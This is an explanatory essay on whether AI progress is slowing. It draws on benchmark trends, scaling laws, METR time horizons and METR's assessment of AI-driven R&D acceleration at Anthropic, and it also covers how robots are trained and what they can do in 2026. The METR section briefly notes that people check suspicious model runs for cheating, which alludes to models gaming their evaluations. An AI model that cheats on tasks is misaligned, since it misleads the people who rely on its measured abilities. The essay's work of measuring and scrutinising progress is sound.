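# Is AI progress slowing, and do robots lag for want of data or of ideas?

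## What slower progress can mean, and how robots are trained

Artificial intelligence has advanced unevenly since 2020. Language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, now solve research-level mathematics problems. Robots have also improved, but they mostly do paid work in places that can be arranged to suit them, such as warehouses. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works* that most tasks involving manipulation, which means handling or assembling objects as opposed to walking or driving, remain in the laboratory. This contrast has fed two disputes, one over whether AI progress as a whole is slowing and the other over whether robots lag because of a lack of training data, a lack of scientific ideas, or the limits of hands, sensors and engineering.

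Language models have improved quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of 50 original problems that were written by professional mathematicians and can take an expert weeks. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4* by Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI had declared the test saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart. AI has also improved quickly at office work on a computer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a rise from roughly 12% to 66.3% on OSWorld, a test of real computer tasks, which is within six points of human performance. The same report puts robots' success on household tasks at 12%.

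GPT-6 Astra shows the contrast within a single model. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested it on eight robot set-ups, from single arms to a humanoid, without giving it any demonstrations to learn from. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one arm and failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts across three platforms. It was also very slow, taking over an hour for one manipulation trial on the humanoid. These samples are tiny, though 11 failures in 11 attempts at inserting a plug are hard to attribute to bad luck.

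### Three meanings of "slower"

"Robots are slower" can mean that robots succeed less often today than language models do, that they improve less each year, or that their yearly improvement is shrinking. Only shrinking improvement, on a measure that stays fixed, is a slowdown. A gap between the two fields at one moment is a lag, which doesn't show that robotics is moving slowly, because a lag can persist while both fields improve equally fast.

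The table uses invented figures: success rates, in per cent, on two imaginary tests that stay the same for four years.

| Invented series | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Robots at a lower level | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Robots with a lower rate | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Robots with a falling rate | 10 | 30 | 42 | 48 | 20, 12, 6 |

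The robots at a lower level trail the language models by 30 points every year and never slow down. The robots with the lower rate don't slow down either, because they gain 5 points each year, but their lag widens from 30 points to 45. Only the robots with the falling rate are slowing, even though they gain 38 points in three years against the language models' 30 and their lag shrinks from 30 points to 22. Judging by the lag could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that robotics has stalled in the first two cases, and the fast catch-up could hide the stall in the third.

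Results from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition in which robots do long household chores in simulation, suggest that robots' ability is still low but has lately improved quickly. The 2025 winner completed 12.4% of its attempts on 50 tasks, and the 2026 winner completed 48.2% on 100 tasks, according to He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and time limits changed between the two editions. In a closer comparison on the original 50 tasks, He and colleagues, who came second in 2026, measured 38.1% for their own system, against 11.2% for the 2025 winner on the public test cases, even though their robots had less time per task. That is a large gain in one year, but it would take at least three measurements to see whether progress is slowing, because one gain has to be compared with another.

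Forecasts are another poor guide to the rate of progress. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson posted a set of "Humanoid Olympic Games", with events such as buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt or opening a door with a key. He thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots beat the test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Even so, according to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that took up the challenge, averaged a success rate of only about 52% on its Olympic tasks.

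A level also depends heavily on the choice of test. GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, but it scored 3% when Adamczewski and Bloom tested it on 68 unsettled conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Robotics results vary similarly between tasks, which an average doesn't show. One system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cooked a simulated brisket in 7 of 10 attempts but failed all 10 attempts to clean a patio. There is also no fixed way to convert points on a mathematics test into points on a housework test, so any claim comparing the two rates of progress is less certain than a claim about either one alone.

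### Where the training examples come from

Robots are at a lower level partly because of how the two kinds of model learn. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the text case. Given the sentence "The kettle is on the stove," a training program shows the model "The" and has it predict the next word. The right answer, "kettle", is already in the text. The program measures how far off the prediction was and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the right word a little more likely. Then it shows "The kettle" and repeats the step. The six words yield five examples, and nobody has to write the answers by hand. Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, trained on about 300 billion of them.

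A robot's controller has to output numbers such as joint angles, wheel speeds and gripper openings many times a second. A sentence about a kettle doesn't include the elbow angle needed to lift it, so the robot's training examples have to pair what it sensed with what it did next. Training on these recordings works much as it does for text. The model predicts the next movements from the camera images and the position of the robot's body, and the program compares those predictions with the recorded movements.

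The BEHAVIOR data are a good example of such recordings. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers supply 200 demonstrations for each of the 100 tasks, about 1,950 hours and 211 million frames in all. Each frame includes views from a head camera and two wrist cameras. The paper's model outputs 23 numbers per time step: three for the moving base, four for the torso, seven for each arm and one for each gripper. It predicts 32 steps at once, or about two seconds of movement, in a batch that roboticists call an action chunk.

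The number of frames in a robot dataset overstates how much distinct data it contains, because one frame looks much like the next. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that much of such a dataset therefore behaves like repeated data. It also cites an estimate that a person would need some 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train today's vision-language models, a comparison central to the argument that robots lack data.

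People made the BEHAVIOR recordings by teleoperation, in which a person moves a set of controls and the robot, here a simulated one, follows. The method's great advantage is that it records movements the robot's own body can perform. Its drawback in the physical world is that every hour of data occupies a robot and an operator. Training a model to copy recorded expert actions is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the model just predicts the expert's next action. Copying has a known weakness in long chores, because small errors accumulate and two moments that look alike can call for different actions. For example, a robot may stand in front of the same closed fridge before fetching the milk and again after putting it back.

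Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert. The robot attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds, and the training program makes rewarded behaviour more likely. This works best when success is easy to detect. Grasping is one example, because a robot can detect whether it is holding something. *Physical AI* describes a 2018 study by Levine and colleagues in which up to 14 robots made more than 800,000 grasp attempts. It is much harder to write a program that can judge whether someone would call a shirt well folded.

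Most developers of ambitious household robots now start with pretraining, in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. They follow it with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on the robot and tasks at hand. Rivière and Denain observe that every leading company working on the hardest manipulation tasks does this. The result is a robot foundation model, and two kinds matter most now.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a model of images and text and learns to output movements. In π0.5, a widely used VLA from Physical Intelligence, a vision-language model processes the scene and a smaller network turns the result into an action chunk. A world-action model instead starts from a model that predicts video or, more generally, how a scene will change. He and colleagues built theirs on Cosmos 3, an NVIDIA model that generates future video frames and movements together.

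The argument for the newer type is roughly that a model of images and text may recognize a red mug but has to learn from scarce robot data what reaching for one involves, while a video model has already been trained on many examples of hands reaching for things. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* presents this argument as a hypothesis, because there are no clean matched comparisons between the two types yet.

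### A data gap and a missing idea

"Robots need more data" and "robots need better ideas" sound like rivals. A formula from language modelling makes the difference fairly exact. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a curve that relates a language model's error to its size and its amount of training text. Such a curve is a scaling law. For a model of fixed size it reduces to

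error = E + B / D^b

where D is the amount of data. E is the floor, the error that would remain however large D became, and it includes whatever error comes from the model being too small. The other term is the reducible error, which *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) glosses as "error from finite dataset size". B sets how large that term is at a given D, and the exponent b sets how quickly it shrinks as D grows.

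A data gap means that the amount of data, D, is small, but the error floor E is low enough and the exponent b high enough that an affordable amount of recording would bring the error down to a useful level. A missing idea means that, under present methods, E is too high or b too low for any feasible amount of data to do this.

The amount of data needed to halve the reducible error depends heavily on the exponent b. Multiplying the data by k divides that error by k^b, so halving it requires k = 2^(1/b), which is about 10 if b = 0.3 and about 1,000 if b = 0.1. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 hours of recordings, about the size of the BEHAVIOR set and about one person's working year. With b = 0.3, the first halving needs about 20,000 hours, which ten operators could record in a year. With b = 0.1, it needs about 2 million hours, which a thousand operators could record in a year. A second halving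 multiplies the total by the same factor, bringing it to 200,000 hours with b = 0.3 and 2 billion with b = 0.1.

The higher exponent is realistic for text. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), fitted a value of about 0.35 for a large collection of web text. At that value, a halving takes roughly seven times the data.

One score cannot reveal which situation a robot is in. Here are three invented robots that all fail 45% of the time today.

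| Invented robot | Floor E (%) | Reducible error now (%) | b | Failure now (%) | Failure with 100 times the data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | 5 | 40 | 0.3 | 45 | 15 |
| Floor too high | 30 | 15 | 0.3 | 45 | 34 |
| Exponent too low | 5 | 40 | 0.1 | 45 | 30 |

Only the robot with a data gap benefits much from the extra recordings. An experimenter has to vary D and measure the error to tell the three apart. Even then, a high error floor would not prove that a scientific idea is missing. *Physical AI* points out that a plateau may come from missing sensing or an unsuitable training objective as well as from an inadequate model. For example, a camera that cannot see the plug is a hardware problem.

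There is some reason to doubt the formula even in the setting it was made for. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication of the 2022 fit, found that the fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates to larger training runs, which are the runs one would want it to predict.

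It is harder to decide what to count as error for a robot than for a language model. A language model's error is its error in predicting text. The natural equivalent for a robot is its error in predicting an expert's movements, but this is a weak guide to whether the robot completes the task. In one set of experiments that *Physical AI* cites, the version of a model with the lowest prediction error did significantly worse at the task than the best version. Failure rate is a better measure, and the power-law form seems to hold for it in at least some cases, such as the three simulated tasks in *The Curse of Precision* (2026). The formula is therefore useful for keeping the arguments clear, but much less useful for forecasting how many hours of recordings it would take to train a robot butler.

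It also shows that both explanations can be true at once, because a better method lowers the amount of data needed. If a new method halves B and leaves b at 0.3, the robot reaches its old error with a tenth of the data. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that, in every domain it tested, better architectures lowered the whole curve without changing its steepness. If the same holds for robotics, new ideas will mostly reduce the hours of recording needed, and a low exponent would be hard to raise. Pretraining has already had a similar effect. In a Toyota Research Institute study that *Physical AI* summarises, a pretrained model, after fine-tuning, matched single-task training with a third to a fifth of the task data.

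The BEHAVIOR results suggest the same conclusion. A VLA that Larchenko and colleagues trained on the 20,000 demonstrations scored 0.392 on a scale that gives partial credit for unfinished chores. A world-action model that He and colleagues trained on the same demonstrations scored 0.434, and then 0.613 after they added specialised components, better tracking of progress through each task and some successful runs from another team's robot policy. Method clearly matters when the demonstrations stay the same. Training time matters too, and Larchenko and colleagues had concluded that it was what their 2025 entry lacked most. But nobody ran a controlled comparison, and Cosmos 3 had been through large-scale pretraining before it was trained on any BEHAVIOR chores. Some of the improvement that seems to come from a better method may come from additional data from outside robotics.

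## Whether AI progress as a whole is slowing

The rate of improvement on the main fixed measures of AI hasn't fallen since late 2024, and it is higher than it was in 2023. Weaker evidence suggests that it has recently risen again. Over the same period, people have said several times that AI progress had stalled or was about to. They were usually right about one ingredient of progress, such as the supply of text.

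### Why people expected a slowdown

In November 2024, Reuters and The Information reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than the laboratories had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had been one of the best-known advocates of scaling, which means training ever larger models on more data with more computing power. He now told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that everyone was looking for the next thing. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay that quotes him, describes how the end of model scaling became the dominant story and argues that it is too early to conclude that scaling is over. In December, Sutskever called training data the "fossil fuel" of AI, because the internet is a finite source of it.

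The supply of public text for training is finite, but developers have not used all of it. Epoch AI has estimated the usable stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for several passes through the same text. Qwen2.5-72B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024, was trained on 18 trillion tokens, according to the model data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That is sixty times what GPT-3 used four years earlier, and it leaves room for about another seventeen-fold rise. Using seventeen times as much text would cut the reducible error to a little over a third of its previous level, at the exponent of 0.35 that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted for web text. After that, developers would need something other than new public text.

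Computing power, or compute, has a much lower exponent. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving a language model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.05 in the scaling formula. He said developers had achieved one such halving and that another would require a further million-fold increase. He thought that trying for one more after that would probably be "game over".

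GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to a disappointed reception. Many users had expected a leap and found it only somewhat better than the models OpenAI had released that spring. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models fail unpredictably on problems unlike their training data, headed his review "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". (Yann LeCun's case that AI needs different architectures altogether concerns how far language models can go, more than how fast they are improving now.)

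Ord's own forecast is still open. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from early 2026, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

The pretraining reports and the disappointment over GPT-5 are no longer recent. Many of the 2024 reports were about a model known inside OpenAI as Orion, which came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. By then OpenAI had found another way to improve its models. Its o1 model, from December 2024, worked through a problem at length before answering, and it outscored GPT-4.5 on most hard tests. The reports were about how much a model improves with each extra unit of pretraining. That improvement can shrink while yearly progress holds steady, because developers can spend more or change the method, and they did both.

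### What the Epoch Capabilities Index shows

Single benchmarks rarely last long enough to reveal a slowdown. Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which launched with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. The statistical method comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

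score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a program looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test are still comparable, as long as other models took both tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

The formula also shows why a single test is a poor guide to the pace of progress. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.1, successive models that gain exactly 10 index points each time, from 130 to 180, would score 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains grow from 15 percentage points to 23 and then shrink to 7, so someone watching only this test would conclude that progress had sped up and then slowed, although the models improved by the same amount at every step.

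Epoch AI found that progress on the index itself had sped up. It took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and compared a straight line through them with a line that bends once. The best-fitting bend was in April 2024, with the record rising by about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line did better than the straight one in 80 to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. Epoch AI didn't test a smooth curve, which might fit just as well and would mean there was no sudden change.

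A later analysis by Epoch AI, with scores up to August 2026, separates reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, from older models, which don't. The record score among reasoning models has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The record scores fall very close to a straight line.

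| Record holder | Release | Index | Fitted trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

GPT-5, the model that supposedly showed that progress was slowing, was almost exactly on trend. It scored 24 points higher than the March 2023 version of GPT-4. But OpenAI had released several models in between, so people compared GPT-5 with what they had been using in June. The best of the models in between, o3-pro, had reached 147.5 only two months before GPT-5.

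Even the non-reasoning models don't show the stall that the press reported in 2024. Their highest score barely moved in the year before Claude 3 Opus came out in February 2024, from 126.2 to 126.5, but rose 11 points in the following year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. If there was a stall, it came in 2023, well before the headlines, though the early scores are rough, with an interval of about nine points for GPT-4. The later rise also counts against the popular explanation that reasoning models caused the speed-up. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same objection using a different measure, on which the faster trend began around February or March 2024, at least six months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

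Whether the pace has changed again since 2024 depends on where the series is cut. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Cutting the series at GPT-5 Pro, only two months after GPT-5, gives 12.8 points a year before the cut and 18.2 after it, which looks like an acceleration of 40%. The index therefore supports a steady pace about as well as an acceleration, but neither cut supports a slowdown.

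Short gaps between records are also weak evidence of a slowdown. By mid-August 2026, Epoch AI had scored no model higher than Claude Fable 5, and the record had fallen two points below the trend line. In September, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, nearly two points above the line.

A steady index doesn't prove that every ability is improving steadily, because the index covers only what its benchmarks test. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress sped up on three of four measures but not on WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restrictive conditions, but notes that there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

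### How long a task models can finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model takes, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

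METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to get the number. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt well over a hundred tasks, and for most of them it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model six times on each task, and people check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally it fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

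chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and failed every time on another third.

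Estimates of how quickly the horizon doubles differ. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up from 2024. Poleg, in *Old/New*, reports METR's later fits as about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* gives about three and a half months for models released from 2024 on. The last column of the table shows how long a one-hour horizon would take to grow to a 40-hour week at each pace.

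| Source | Models counted | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 1 hour to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 37 months |
| Poleg, whole series | 2019 to April 2026 | 188 days | 3.8 times | 33 months |
| Poleg, recent part | 2023 to April 2026 | 129 days | 7.1 times | 23 months |
| *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* | 2024 and 2025 | 3.5 months | 11 times | 19 months |

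The estimates differ mainly because they start at different dates. Those with later start dates show faster growth, as we would expect if growth were speeding up rather than slowing.

The 80% horizon is a better place to look for signs of a problem. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, no better than some older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Putting both figures into the formula gives s = 0.58, and the same curve implies a 95% horizon of about two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. These are extrapolations far beyond what METR would vouch for. It doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones would spoil the result. Still, they give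 a sense of what Marcus is complaining about, since a model that succeeds half the time on an afternoon's work isn't much use to someone who can't check the results.

Reliability is low, but it may be rising as fast as everything else. METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* disagreed, seeing stagnation at 80% after GPT-4, rapid improvement while laboratories scaled up reinforcement learning, and then a return to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. This is the closest thing to a measured slowdown in the horizon data. It doesn't fit well with the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. The slope before reinforcement learning was also already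 exponential, so a return to it would still mean exponential growth.

The series can't reliably measure the newest models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long. If the curve seems to flatten from here, the cause may be the limits of the test rather than slower progress.

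### Benchmarks that fell, and benchmarks that changed

Sceptics have often chosen a test that models were failing and treated it as a lasting limit. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* said that a chart of the GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, would be mostly "a flat line". By February 2026 Google was reporting a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In March the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released a harder one, ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The best model at its release scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

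These collapses are good evidence against the claim that progress has hit a wall, but weaker evidence that it is accelerating, because the index formula uses an S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores stay near zero while models improve towards its difficulty, then rise quickly as models pass it. So neither the flat stretch of ARC-AGI-2 scores nor the steep rise that followed is much evidence about the pace of progress.

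Some of the most striking comparisons aren't like for like either. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, the ARC Prize Foundation also recorded 99.9% for it with only the harness changed. A harness is the software that surrounds a model and manages what it can see and do. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose steeply, but its problems were corrected during that period, so the exact size of the gain is unclear, though there is little doubt that scores improved. Stanford HAI warns more generally that AI is progressing faster than the evaluations built to measure it, and that doubts about the reliability of benchmarks are growing.

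Firms can take years to reorganise around a tool that already works, so neither slow adoption nor a sales boom shows how fast models are improving. Developers also sometimes choose to pause. In summer 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement-learning runs for two weeks, according to Axios, and in September Reuters reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Those decisions may well lower the measured rate of progress in later months, but a slowdown they caused wouldn't be evidence that the methods have run out.

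### Why mathematics and code gained most

The move from pretraining to reinforcement learning changed which abilities improve fastest. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes out a long solution to a problem with a known answer, such as an algebra problem, and is rewarded if a program finds the final answer correct. Nobody has to write example solutions, so the finite supply of text matters less.

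The drawback is that the model learns little from each attempt. A solution ten thousand tokens long may yield only a single verdict, right or wrong, whereas ordinary text of the same length gives the model ten thousand predictions to correct. The training therefore takes a lot of computing, and it only works if solutions are easy to check.

It also teaches models to use longer computation when they answer. A reasoning model can spend thousands of tokens trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. Ord thinks that this longer computation accounts for most of what reinforcement learning has added, and that the costs are becoming excessive. His example is an early version of o3, which wrote about as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he guessed that hiring a person online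 to solve it would cost less than $5. He also concedes that longer computation might keep METR's horizons rising, because the benchmark doesn't account for the higher cost of producing the answers.

Mathematics and programming suit this method unusually well because a program can compare two numbers, run code against tests or verify a formal proof, often within seconds. It can't judge so quickly, or perhaps at all, whether a company chose the right strategy. *A Bear Case* predicted that reinforcement learning would not "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification", and would leave models reliable in some fixed settings and prone to fail outside them. Ord made a milder version of the point in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026. He wrote that laboratories train hardest on abilities that have checkable rewards and commercial value, so benchmark gains are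 now weaker evidence of progress in other abilities than they were before reasoning models.

METR's own results give this some support. Its tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether a model succeeded. When METR instead graded the work as a whole, as a colleague might, models scored substantially lower. They also did worse on messier tasks. The exception in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, WeirdML V2, covers a setting that recent training had neglected, as the sceptics would expect.

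But most of this evidence is about levels of performance, not rates of improvement. Showing that progress on messy work has slowed would require measuring it several times in the same way, which few people have done. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam pointed to one such measure, OpenAI's tests of its models on real research tasks, and read the results as flat. If he is right, this is a better argument for a slowdown than any available in 2024, because it concerns work that people actually want done. But it relies on a single company's set of tasks.

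*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* explains why such a plateau might last. It argues that nobody becomes good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. Better learning from small amounts of data wouldn't help, because the relevant data often doesn't exist. Simulation wouldn't help either, partly because automated researchers couldn't judge success at a task they don't yet understand. This is a fairly good argument from first principles. If it's right, progress will be uneven, with some fields advancing quickly while others stall until someone deploys models in them and collects the results.

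### Signs of acceleration inside Anthropic

The most recent measurement covers a single company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

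The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It attributes most of the acceleration, which it guesses is about 80%, to AI, which Anthropic's researchers use mainly as an assistant.

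Anthropic could double its speed while the record across all companies stayed close to a straight line partly because it was catching up. On Epoch AI's public figures, the best Claude model gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, when it was three points behind GPT-5. Over the next eight months it gained at a rate of 22 points a year and ended with the record. That is 1.7 times the earlier pace, but some of the extra speed went into reaching the frontier rather than advancing it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. It also gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic alone, depending on the method of analysis, and the low end would mean hardly any acceleration.

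The result depends a great deal on unreleased models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Outsiders can't check those models. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

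METR raises two further doubts, Infobae reports. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, as Ord also objects. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model sped up their own work by up to twelve times, but METR considers their answers very weak evidence because they gave them with little thought and individual productivity differs from the company's. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

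A doubling is therefore plausible at Anthropic but unproven for the field. The assessment does make it hard to believe that progress at a leading laboratory, which has better information than anyone outside, had quietly stalled by autumn 2026.

### What could slow progress from 2027

Slower growth in compute could still slow AI progress. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger training projects take longer to build and that investors, unsure of the returns, will want to see what one project earns before they fund a larger one. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists forecasting mistakes, including the assumption that inputs will keep growing at the same rate.

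Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizons. In their model, horizons depend on compute and algorithms, and investment in compute also drives progress in algorithms because researchers need compute for experiments. Since compute and horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the growth rate of horizons must be proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halved, a doubling time of seven months would become fourteen.

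Better algorithms can partly offset the need for more compute, at least for a while. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that pace, better algorithms alone would provide the equivalent of Ord's factor of a million in about eight years. But if algorithms improve only because compute for experiments keeps growing, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, algorithmic progress would slow as growth in compute slows.

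They explicitly exclude from their model the possibility that AI could keep speeding up its own development without more hardware. METR's findings at Anthropic matter most here, because progress strictly proportional to compute wouldn't accelerate without faster growth in compute. If most of the acceleration comes from AI doing part of the research, progress depends less closely on compute than it did before 2025, and a chip shortage would slow it less than the model implies. If the acceleration is mostly Anthropic catching up, or mostly an effect of easily checked tests, the link may be as close as before.

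METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It said it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and that its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the eleven weeks. The twelve months end in the autumn of 2027, and 2027 is the first year in which Ord expects appreciable slowing.

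## What robots can do in 2026, and how fast that is changing

Robots can now get around buildings, streets and the seabed well enough for companies to charge for it, and they can pick goods in warehouses. They are much less reliable with anything fiddly or unfamiliar, though that has improved even since the start of 2026. Epoch AI's February 2026 assessment is a useful baseline because it defines what a robot must do to count as capable of each task.

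### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

Rivière and Denain chose five industrial tasks, six household tasks and three that are mostly navigation. For each task, they looked for the best robot of any shape. They counted only robots that perceive and act without a person in control, which excludes most industrial robots in use today because those follow scripts. They judged reliability, speed compared with a person, cost and transfer, which means success with objects, places, tasks or robots that were not in the training data.

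Each task went into one of five categories. "Early research" means robots have managed only fragments of the task. "Significant limits" means individual skills work in the laboratory under severe constraints, and "validated" means most of the required skills work there with reasonable reliability. "Pilot" means real use within a small area or scope, and "production" means commercial use with proven economic value.

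| Task | Category | What robots had done by February 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Positioned the planks of a simple shelf | Screws, brackets and tools |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Grilled meat, made an omelette and a sandwich | Pasta, salad, learning a new recipe |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Plugged cables into exposed ports | Work inside a cramped case |
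| Insert small objects | Significant limits | Used keys, put earphones in their case | New locks and new objects |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Poured from a watering can | Aim, and new plants |
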